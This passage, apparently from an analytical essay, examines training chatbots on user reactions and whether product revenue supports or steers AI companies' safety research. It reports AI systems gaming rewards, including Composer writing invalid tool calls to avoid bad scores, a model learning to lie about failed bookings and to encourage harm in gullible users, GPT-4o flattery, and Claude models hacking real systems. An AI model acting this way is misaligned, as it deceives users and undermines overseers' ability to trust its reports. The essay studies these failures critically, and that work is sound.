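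Helpfulness clearly fell, by a little over 4% in the moderate version and by 16% in the aggressive one. The scale is arbitrary, so the 16% drop doesn't mean that a sixth of the answers became useless.

The small gain in hearts was not worth the increase in goodbyes. At the rates in the table, a million replies from the aggressive version would contain about 20,800 more goodbyes than the baseline's, or 74 for every extra heart. Many of them may have been harmless, but both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and when one user typed gibberish, the aggressive version responded with repeated goodbyes. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart.

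The reward model was also bad at distinguishing true answers from false ones. It gave lower scores to refusals, even appropriate ones, because people rarely send a heart when a chatbot refuses their request. Meta relied on the safety score to counteract this, but unsafe replies still became slightly more common.

It was nevertheless good at predicting hearts. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that Meta saw in live tests. It remained fairly accurate even after the researchers trained the chatbot to score well on it. Its score rose 18% for the moderate version and 33% for the aggressive one, while hearts rose 9.7% and 28%. The training therefore did roughly what Meta had asked for, but a heart is weak evidence of a useful answer, and it became weaker once the chatbot was trained to get hearts.

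### When the prediction fails too

In another project at Meta, a reward model also stopped predicting what users would do. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The project's stated goal was engagement. The main reward came from trained annotators who compared replies, but the researchers also tried predicting heart and thumb reactions and whether the user would write again within ten minutes.

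A reward model trained on customers' conversations rated version 12's replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with the usual 50–65% for a successful version. A second reward model, trained on in-house conversations, did so only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, active users engaged 2.9% less than before. The model had learned to write emoji-heavy replies that the first reward model overrated and users didn't care for. Nie and colleagues now aim to keep the first reward model's rate below 65%, and they treat a large gap between the two reward models' rates as a warning.

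They also looked into why customers' reactions made a poor target:

- Users often skip the thumbs-up when a chatbot asks a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so a model trained on thumbs learns to answer at length without asking.
- Users often react at the end of a conversation, when both sides are exchanging pleasantries.
- Some kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play, have a different balance of positive and negative reactions from others, so a reward model can score well by recognising the topic and ignoring the quality of the reply.
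- A user who is already pleased may reward a mediocre reply.

They concluded that predictions of users' reactions were unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning, but kept them as one of the scores for ranking candidate replies. The best replies went into the next round of training. This weakens the influence of thumbs-ups without removing it. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) instead predicts several user behaviours over different periods, so that developers can see which one a model is exploiting and penalise it.

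These are good ways to avoid drawing wrong conclusions about engagement. But version 12 counted as a failure because engagement fell. If a version had increased engagement by making people more dependent on it, both reward models might have scored it highly.

### Do real users catch a model that cheats?

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, is much more optimistic about training on live use. To train Composer, its coding model, Cursor releases a version, turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model, tests it for regressions and releases it again. The cycle takes about five hours. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and delays fell by 10.3%. The paper doesn't give margins of error or the number of cycles these gains took.

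Composer also learned two ways to cheat. One involved tool calls, the fixed-format requests it writes to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally threw away examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to write invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because part of its reward depended on its edits and there was no penalty for code it hadn't written. It would have edited less and less if Cursor hadn't changed the reward. Training on thumbs ratings had discouraged clarifying questions at Meta, while Cursor's original reward encouraged too many. Neither company wanted its result, and both results came from a detail of how reactions were turned into scores.

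Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is a bigger risk in live training than in simulation, but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation simply gets a higher score. Real users are trying to get something done, so they notice when the model's work fails, and each attempt to cheat "essentially becomes a bug report".

This argument is reasonable for code, because programmers can often tell within the hour whether an edit works, and they delete it if it doesn't. But Cursor's own example is less reassuring. Cursor caught the clarifying questions by monitoring how often Composer made edits, and it doesn't mention any complaints from users. The argument also holds only if the reward "truly captures what users want", which is what's in doubt. Code with a hidden security flaw can stay in a project for years, and Cursor would count it as a success.

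### A simulation of users who can't see everything

Users can object only to what they notice. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already tested what happens when users don't notice, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model.

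In one setting, the user asked the model to book something, such as a flight. The booking tool returned an error, which the user couldn't see. Simulated users tended to give bad feedback when the model admitted the problem, so it learned to tell them that the booking had gone through.

The researchers then had another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the model from learning to lie about bookings. Instead, it learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. Users would have discovered a false booking at the airport, but if they stayed at home they might never have realised that anything was wrong.

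A second setting imitated therapy. Users described a temptation, such as drugs or theft, and most of them rewarded sensible advice. The researchers made 2% of the users reward encouragement to give in, and gave those users backgrounds suggesting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and give everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the backgrounds didn't mention gullibility, so it could identify those users from other clues.

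The harmful behaviour is hard to detect with ordinary tests. When only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety training data, even up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the behaviour but improved the test scores, so a developer could have concluded that the problem was under control.

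The researchers also let the model write out its reasoning before replying. It almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had told it. A developer who relied on reading this reasoning to catch the problem would have found a sincere-looking argument instead of an admission.

The main weakness is that the researchers decided what the simulated users would reward. They showed what training does with such feedback, but not how many real people give it. They argued that a small minority would be enough to cause these problems. The models were also small by today's standards, although the same problems appeared in the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2.

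*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) tests a model with simulated users who ask whether a delusional idea is true. An earlier conversation shows whether each user trusts AI or is sceptical of it. The researchers expected a model to learn to agree with the trusting users and correct the sceptical ones. They optimise the model's written instructions instead of retraining it, hoping that people can then read the strategy that earned the reward.

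### How GPT-4o learned to flatter

In April 2025, about five months after the simulation study, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million users a week. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and an additional reward signal based on real users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a frank reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on approval, and a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight *w*, the flattering reply wins when

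0.6 + 0.9*w* > 0.8 + 0.5*w*

which is true whenever *w* is above 0.5. At 0.45 the training favours frankness, and at 0.55 it favours flattery. Several small changes can push a model past such a point even if none of them would do so alone.

OpenAI had several chances to notice the sycophancy. The update did well on automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that it felt slightly off. But OpenAI hadn't asked them to look for sycophancy and had no launch test for it, although flattering people was against its own Model Spec. It was researching related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on ChatGPT, but hadn't yet made that research part of the launch process.

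OpenAI therefore had to weigh favourable numbers against a few experts' unease. It launched the update because users had liked it, and later said this was "the wrong call".

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. The new version paid people compliments, but it also agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

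OpenAI then changed its rules for launches. It promised to block releases over problems with deception, reliability or personality, even when it couldn't measure them precisely and the A/B tests looked good. It also added sycophancy tests, gave more weight to hands-on testing and planned an optional early trial for users who wanted to give direct feedback. It said that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice would become a more meaningful part of its safety work. This is a well-documented case of a product improving a laboratory's safety work, though OpenAI learned what to change by releasing the model to the public.

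### Did retention help choose the model?

OpenAI's explanation focused on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but later reporting suggests that retention also mattered. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. OpenAI had tested several candidates for the April update with users, and a version known internally as HH performed best. Four employees said users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily.

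The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH did too much to keep conversations going and validate the user. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that performance metrics took priority over the team's objections.

If this account is right, customers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings helped train the candidate models, and their return rates helped OpenAI choose between them. Removing the ratings from training would not have removed the influence of return rates. A company that repeatedly releases whichever candidate brings the most people back is still optimising for retention, even if it never trains a reward model to predict retention.

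This also makes OpenAI's first remedy look incomplete. In its initial statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". That would help if it meant asking people a month later whether the advice had been good, but not if it meant measuring whether they came back, because by the employees' account HH did well on that too.

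Replacing HH didn't fully solve the problem. OpenAI went back to a version from March, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, seemed to consider that version too sycophantic as well, since he wrote that the "last couple of" updates had been. OpenAI didn't go back further because it wanted to keep the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

OpenAI already had reason to be cautious about treating heavy use as a sign of success. It had worked with MIT on a month-long study of 981 people who used ChatGPT daily. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't show ChatGPT harmed them, since lonely or distressed people may turn to a chatbot more. Either way, a rise in use could mean that the product is helping more people or that more people are in trouble.

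OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement", and a spokeswoman told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people returning to ChatGPT shows that they find it useful. That is often true, but in October 2025 an internal memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed the company's records on sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026), so more evidence about how the two are connected may become public.

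### Do people approve of conversations that could harm them?

The GPT-4o update showed that people can like a flattering model on average. It didn't show whether they like the particular conversations that might do them harm. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied this at Anthropic, with colleagues from outside the company. They used Clio to analyse 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 and looked for three dangers:

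- Claude might confirm or encourage a false belief.
- The user might let Claude decide what is right and wrong.
- The user might hand over a personal decision or action, such as a message ending a relationship.

The researchers call this "disempowerment potential". They measured the potential for harm because they could rarely tell from a single conversation what somebody truly valued or what they did next. A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then graded the rest for each danger as none, mild, moderate or severe.

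Severe cases were rare. The most common, severe distortion of beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. Severe cases of the other two were rarer, but each occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe problem, compared with under 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of all use.

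Claude rarely caused these problems by inventing facts. More often, a user already suspected something, Claude agreed emphatically, and the user built on the answer. Some people came to believe that relatives or government agencies were conspiring against them, and Claude replied "CONFIRMED". In 0.048% of conversations there were signs that the user had adopted a false belief, and some of these users ended relationships or confronted people because of it. Others sent messages that Claude had written for them and immediately regretted it, using phrases such as "it wasn't me".

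These rates are approximate. The larger model's grades were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since it counts "moderate" as agreeing with "severe". The small model also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations. The figures for actual harm leave out people who acted on bad advice and never came back to mention it.

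To find out what users thought, the researchers examined a different set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three dangers, conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-ups than average.

When there were signs of actual harm, users who had apparently adopted a false belief still gave more thumbs-ups than average, but those who had apparently acted against their own values, or adopted a judgment that wasn't theirs, gave far fewer. This is probably because people in the second group knew that something had gone wrong, as they often expressed regret. Someone who now believes in a conspiracy thinks that Claude helped them see the truth. Ratings can therefore reveal harm that users recognise, but users who have been successfully deceived can still give good ratings.

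This supports the 2024 simulation's assumption that some real users reward replies that may be bad for them. The share of such users it assumed may also be close to the real one. Anthropic's researchers found moderate or severe signs of vulnerability in at least 31,000 of the 1.5 million conversations, or about 2%. But a vulnerable person doesn't necessarily reward bad advice, and the study didn't test whether Claude had learned to treat such people differently.

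The ratings have limits too. Each one covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a franker answer. People who leave ratings may not be typical users. Some of the flagged conversations may have been helpful, since a person who asks for the exact words to leave a bad relationship might need them. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their results could reflect a lasting human desire to defer to others.

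The researchers also checked whether Anthropic's own training would pass on the preference they had found in the ratings. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited Claude to take over the user's judgment, and Claude generated 32 replies to each. A reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers then picked the best reply from larger and larger groups of them. If the reward model favoured disempowering replies, it should have picked them more often as the groups grew, and less often if it disfavoured them. The rate changed little in either direction.

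This result is mildly encouraging, because the reward model didn't show the strong preference that raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would suggest. It also means training with this reward model wouldn't do much to remove the problem. The prompts were artificial and the AI grader was inconsistent, so a small effect in either direction could have gone unnoticed.

Anthropic could do this study only because it had a popular product. The results are unflattering and give the company a reason to distrust one of its cheapest sources of training data.

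### A better warning than a goal

Customers' reactions are most useful when they prompt someone to investigate. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Reactions don't have to be typical or even fair to be worth investigating. If one user reports that a model deleted their files, a developer can read the conversation to find out whether it's true, which takes a few minutes if it's a false alarm.

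A reward has to meet a much higher standard, because training makes the replies that the score overrates more common. Before Meta rewarded replies for getting hearts, only 0.72% of its model's replies contained "bye", and researchers could easily have dismissed the link between hearts and goodbyes as a quirk of the data.

Customers' reactions are safest as a training goal when users can soon check the result themselves and the model can't easily change their idea of a good result. Working code comes fairly close to meeting both conditions, although Cursor still needed its own monitoring. Advice about a marriage or a suspected conspiracy meets neither, because the user may not learn for years whether it was right, and the conversation itself can change what they believe and want. Customers' approval is therefore especially weak evidence that a method will work on systems that know more than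 their overseers.

It's also hard to use the same kind of reaction both to train a model and to check it for problems. OpenAI trained the April update partly to win users' approval, then treated their approval in the A/B test as a reason to release it. The test was likely to go well whether the model had become more useful or only more agreeable. The testers' opinion was better evidence because the model hadn't trained on it, but they couldn't stop the launch. OpenAI's new rules allow such objections to block a release. Those rules will be hardest to follow when testers are worried about a model that customers like and keep using.

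## Does product revenue support Anthropic's safety research or steer it?

Anthropic's study of disempowering conversations made its own product look bad, and the company published it anyway. Claude's users supplied the data, and their subscriptions probably supplied some of the money. Anthropic's case for selling Claude is that important safety research needs an arrangement like this. It has roughly four premises:

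1. Some dangers appear only in the strongest models, and some safety methods work only on them.
2. Safety researchers need to develop those models themselves, which is very expensive.
3. Selling the models can pay for this.
4. A company can sell them and still put its purpose first when the two conflict.

Anthropic's 2023 essay on AI safety argued for the first premise at length, touched on the second, left the third unstated and called the fourth a "balancing act." The conclusion also depends on the research being worth more than any harm Anthropic does by speeding up AI development. A note titled *Anthropic* on Andy Matuschak's website complained that the essay never discussed incentives, although the founders, funders and employees would all have strong reasons to go faster. The criticism is fair because the fourth premise is mostly about incentives.

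Anthropic's chief executive has since expanded on the company's hope that rivals will copy safer methods. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which market pressure leads other companies to adopt responsible practices. Amodei's main example is recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies usually then take more interest in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. If recruits matter most, this argument supports being an attractive employer more than it supports selling a product, though sales help pay staff.

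### Does safety research need the strongest models?

Some of Anthropic's safety research clearly depends on having capable models. In 2026, Claude models broke into real companies' systems during tests of their hacking skills, after Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists the team's assessment of these incidents among its recent work. Researchers couldn't have used a model that was unable to hack to learn whether it would stop when the evidence suggested that its targets were real. But the ability to hack also made the break-ins possible.

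Other research can be done on small models, and some of it is better done that way. In 2023, Anthropic planned to study deception by training it into models too weak to do harm, because the same experiment on a powerful model would be dangerous. The 2024 experiment in which a chatbot learned to manipulate gullible users also mainly used a small model.

A lab that needs a strong model for safety research doesn't necessarily need to lead the field or sell anything. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began releasing Claude only after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Anthropic could do this because investors were funding it, and doing it again would be much harder now that a new model costs so much more. Amodei also accepts that the Race to the Top works to some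 extent for a company that isn't in the lead.

The second premise has become a little weaker since Anthropic started working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who get roughly the access of an employee. Amodei wants the law to require all frontier companies to accept them. These evaluators check a company's safety practices, so they don't replace a research team. But a company that can give them that much access could also give some to outside researchers, who wouldn't have to build a frontier model or find customers for it.

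### Can sales pay for it?

By 2026, Anthropic's revenue exceeded its computing costs, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, a newsletter on the company's filing to go public. Mowshowitz put its cash flow for the first half of the year at $3.9 billion. The filing also shows a loss of about $80 billion, but he explains that this came from revaluing notes that investors could convert into shares, after the shares had risen in value. In the third quarter, revenue reached $16.8 billion and adjusted operating profit was about $1.8 billion, a margin of 11%.

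This is a change from the years when investors had to cover Anthropic's costs, and it makes the third premise stronger than it was in 2023. But it gives Anthropic little freedom to slow down. Its roughly $800 billion in computing commitments equals nearly twelve years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Unless the payments are spread over more than a decade, Anthropic has to keep growing fast to meet them.

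The filing also ties that growth to the kind of progress that worries safety researchers. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's business plan centers on recursive self-improvement, which means using AI models to build better ones, and the company tells investors it will lose to its rivals without it. In his essay, Amodei calls it dangerous and ill-advised to take this to the extreme, where models build their successors with no human involvement. The money for safety research therefore depends on a plan that Anthropic thinks could become unsafe if taken far enough.

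### How much of the money goes to safety?

Mowshowitz's ten main takeaways from the filing cover cash, growth, computing commitments and control of the company. None includes the share of spending, staff or computing power that goes to safety research. He thought Anthropic was trying to sound like a normal company and was playing down the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety.

Even a small share of Anthropic's revenue would be a lot of money by charitable standards. Open Philanthropy, long one of the largest donors to AI safety, expected to spend about $40 million through its 2025 call for proposals in technical safety research. One percent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 is $168 million. That call was only part of what donors give, and the 1% is illustrative, not an estimate of Anthropic's spending. Still, a researcher who needs a lot of computing power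 might prefer a company to a charity because of this difference in scale.

Donors, however, can pay for research that no company has a reason to fund, including research into whether Anthropic's own safety claims are true. Anthropic's commercial success may eventually help fund such work, because its seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). The co-founders will decide how much of that goes to AI safety.

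A published percentage would also be hard to interpret. Anthropic's alignment team tests models for dangerous behaviour, but it also develops the "ideal persona" for Claude and the data that trains Claude to be helpful. A researcher who makes Claude more honest is doing safety research and also improving a product. Anthropic could honestly count all of that as safety spending. The most useful figure would be the computing power and staff devoted to alignment science, which tests the company's safety methods, because customers have little reason to pay for that work.

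Staff numbers have the same problem. Anthropic recently moved some researchers from improving models' capabilities to safety. Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, describes them as "a substantial number". That is good news, but the phrase could mean twenty people or two hundred.

### Who can overrule the investors?

Anthropic's filing describes an unusual structure that leaves public shareholders with little control.

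| Who | What they control | Financial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None for the trustees, by design |
| The seven co-founders | One special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters | None from that share, but they own others |
| Public shareholders | Most of the remaining votes | Their shares |

If every public shareholder voted to replace the directors whom the Trust doesn't choose, the founders could still outvote them. The shares held mainly by Anthropic's strategic business partners generally carry no votes. The Trust is supposed to be an independent body whose members know about AI safety, national security, public policy or social enterprise. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor who has followed the Trust, noted that its appointees became a majority of the board in April 2026.

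However, Mowshowitz writes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that it looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety. According to Fortune, the founders' special vote lapses if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds the share. The Trust would matter much more after that.

None of this guarantees a research budget. The Trust can choose directors, but the directors and managers decide what to spend. A board of sincere, disinterested people could still cut interpretability research because they believed Anthropic had to keep up with OpenAI first. The founders, who have more of their own money at stake, could do the same.

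The structure also limits only people who act through votes. Customers can leave, rivals can release a better model, and employees who hold shares may be unhappy if the price falls. One of Zarkesh's examples of a safety policy giving way to competition is Anthropic's decision, later reversed, to drop zero data retention, an arrangement under which an AI company doesn't store a customer's prompts and answers. Mowshowitz lists "data retention issues" with the model Fable among his reasons for Anthropic's weak third quarter. If customers caused the reversal, they influenced a safety policy without having a vote.

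### Why did Anthropic drop its promise to pause?

In 2023, Anthropic said it would soon promise to develop models beyond a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards, and this promise became part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In February 2026, Anthropic removed the commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions. Zarkesh attributes this to competitive pressure.

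The usual argument against Anthropic stopping alone is that it would achieve little and might make things worse. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a forum post by StanislavKrym (2026), illustrated this with numbers. If AI has an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic develops it quickly, and a 60% chance when anyone else does, then stopping only lowers the chance from 80% to 60%.

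That comparison leaves out the chance that a pause would persuade others to slow down. Suppose AI has a 95% chance of going well if everyone slows down, and let *q* be the chance that Anthropic's pause brings this about. Pausing is then the better choice when

0.95*q* + 0.6(1 − *q*) > 0.8

which means that *q* has to be above about 57%. But if a rival would be nearly as careful as Anthropic, with a 75% chance of success, a *q* above 25% is enough. The numbers are invented, but they show how much the case for keeping up depends on Anthropic's opinion of its competitors.

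Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic and left about three months before writing the letter, thinks this opinion is biased. Anthropic has a reason to keep thinking badly of its rivals, because a more charitable view would make racing them harder to justify. Zarkesh worries that the company will find reasonable-sounding objections to almost any slowdown agreement that would make it lose its position. Ben Thompson, a business analyst, makes the related argument in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (2026) that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively. Both arguments could hold even if everyone at Anthropic is sincere. Zarkesh describes its employees and leaders as altruistic, and thinks that's part of the problem, because altruistic people find it especially painful to consider that their work might be harmful.

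Anthropic might still pause without the commitment, but outsiders can no longer point to a rule and say that Anthropic has broken it. Being able to do that was a large part of the commitment's value.

### What did the six-week delay achieve?

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up the model, from theft. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

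Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. The wait is an experiment, and it is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants governments to require at first.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effects with a model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these medians:

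| Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Delay one pretraining run by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later |
| Wait 14 days before using each new model in capabilities research | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and of nearly all office work about 4 weeks later |
| Wait 60–90 days | About 2 months later, and about 3.5–5 months later |

The first figure is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this figure. The other two rows assume that the waiting period stays in force throughout the rapid progress the group expects, and the estimates are highly uncertain.

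The 2–3 days measure how much later the danger arrives, which isn't quite what Anthropic said the delay was for. The delay could still be well worth having if Anthropic's researchers find a serious flaw in how they align the new model, or if better security stops somebody from stealing it. It is hard to tell from outside whether six weeks is long enough for that. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress and an agreement with China.

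A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the six-week delay was "safety-washing", since Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and been about to use the computing power for their later training anyway. Another commenter replied that Amodei had made the claim so publicly that an employee would probably expose it if it were false. That makes an outright lie less likely, but the delay could still have been partly a sacrifice and partly convenient.

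The delay is still some evidence for the fourth premise. Amodei announced it less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, when a cautious company would normally avoid telling new shareholders that its next product might be late. The delay also went further than the filing had suggested. In October, Mowshowitz read the filing as ruling out any slowdown by Anthropic alone, apart from accepting embedded evaluators, but by the end of November Anthropic had delayed a training run on its own. However, it has made no binding commitment, so it could choose not to do so next time.

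### Do sales speed up the race?

Anthropic's critics argue that selling frontier models brings dangerous AI closer, and that the need to sell changes which safety research Anthropic does. These claims are easy to confuse, but the evidence for the first is much stronger.

Amodei concedes part of it, writing that "being ahead also accelerates the field". According to Zarkesh, Anthropic was at first unsure whether it should do capabilities research at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually considered progress towards recursive self-improvement desirable. Zarkesh now thinks Anthropic has sped up the race considerably by advancing the frontier, putting pressure on OpenAI and Google, and helping Chinese developers, who can train their own models on Claude's answers. This last effect follows fairly directly from having a product, since outside developers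 couldn't copy the answers of a model that Anthropic kept internal.

In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it. The organisers also cited the pause commitments that Anthropic had dropped. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the physicist Max Tegmark, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). Some signers wanted AI to develop faster, so the statement doesn't show that they agreed on what Anthropic should have done instead. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) describes Anthropic as a $1 trillion company that is losing the allies who helped create it.

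So8res (2026) argues in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* that anyone who takes on the responsibility of building the technology has an even greater responsibility to change the circumstances that made racing seem necessary. He doesn't say for certain that building it is wrong for someone who can do it more safely than the competition. Anthropic can point to its work on regulation, its proposals for legislation and its training delay as efforts to change those circumstances. The disagreement is largely about whether these are anywhere near enough.

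Anthropic's defenders have a good argument that OpenAI and Google would still be competing if Anthropic had never existed, perhaps less carefully. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) is strongly critical overall but accepts that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices and that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answers that Anthropic is running two races at once, one to superintelligence and one to better safety, and that rivals will join both. If the best practices to come out of the safety race are still inadequate, as he believes, it's a bad bargain.

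How bad this is depends on how hard alignment turns out to be. If alignment mainly requires competence and care, a rich company that has both may do more good by leading than by holding back. If nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligent system, extra time is more useful than another well-run laboratory. Mowshowitz (2026) similarly argues in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic looks good to people who think its approach can solve the problem, and that otherwise "things look rather grim for everyone".

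### Do sales change which research is done?

This is harder to show. In the letter, Zarkesh writes mostly about speed and cooperation between companies, and praises Anthropic for publishing valuable alignment research. Mrinank Sharma, who led the study of disempowering conversations, resigned in February 2026. He wrote in a public letter that it was hard to let values govern actions, including at Anthropic, where people felt pressure to set aside what mattered most. That is a serious statement from the head of a safeguards research team, but it was a general remark, with no example of a project that Anthropic cancelled or changed for the sake of sales.

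If product revenue changed Anthropic's research agenda, the best example may be process supervision. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that "process-oriented learning" might be the most promising way to train safe and transparent systems up to human level and somewhat beyond, and it considered using only this method for training. By 2026, as Elicit's Stuhlmüller observed, developers were training all the leading models on outcomes. Customers pay for finished work, so a company that refused to train on outcomes would probably have lost them.

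Even so, this doesn't meet all three requirements for saying that a product reshaped the research. The plan is on record and the direction of the industry is fairly clear, but the link to sales is missing. Outcome training may have become common because it produced more capable models, which safety researchers also wanted to study. Anthropic had planned to study mixtures of the two methods, so training on outcomes wasn't necessarily a departure from its plan.

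The reversal on data retention could have a more direct effect. When a business customer's conversations aren't stored, nobody can search them later for failures. Research projects could continue, but with less evidence about work done for companies, which studies of real conversations already tend to miss. Zarkesh presents the reversal as a change in safety policy, so the effect on research is an inference.

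Some of the evidence points the other way. Anthropic published the study of disempowering conversations, and it reported on its own models' break-ins weeks before it filed to sell shares. It also moved researchers from capabilities to safety, the opposite of what one would expect if sales were steadily displacing safety work.

A harder test would be a result that threatened the business. In 2023, Anthropic said that if alignment proved close to impossible, its job would be to collect the evidence and sound the alarm. It also said it should always act as if this might be true until it had good evidence otherwise. Amodei still says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. A report on one model's bad behaviour can be embarrassing, but customers can wait for the next model. Evidence that later models won't be safe either would leave Anthropic with no safe model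 to sell them.

Sales could influence such a result without anyone suppressing it. Researchers might ask for more proof of bad news than of good, or keep trying one more fix before calling a method hopeless. Zarkesh already had doubts about the company but didn't fully recognise this kind of motivated reasoning until after leaving. Embedded evaluators might notice it sooner, provided that they don't depend on Anthropic for money and Anthropic can't stop them from publishing.

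## How has ChatGPT's growth changed safety research at OpenAI?

OpenAI's Superalignment team is an obvious candidate for a safety project given up for the sake of sales. OpenAI set up the team in 2023 and promised it a large amount of computing power, but closed it ten months later. One of the team's two leaders complained that safety had lost out to products. It is hard to name a similar case at Anthropic.

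OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a research preview, and by October 2025 about 800 million people were using it every week. Growth like that can crowd out research in ordinary ways. Running ChatGPT takes processors that researchers could have used. Managers can move people to the product, set launch dates that leave less time for testing, change whom safety researchers report to, or judge teams by how many people use ChatGPT. Each has a documented case at OpenAI, though the work crowded out wasn't always alignment research.

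### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. OpenAI gave the team four years to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. The team planned to build an automated researcher with roughly human abilities, check that it was trustworthy, and run many copies of it on the rest of the problem. OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over the four years.

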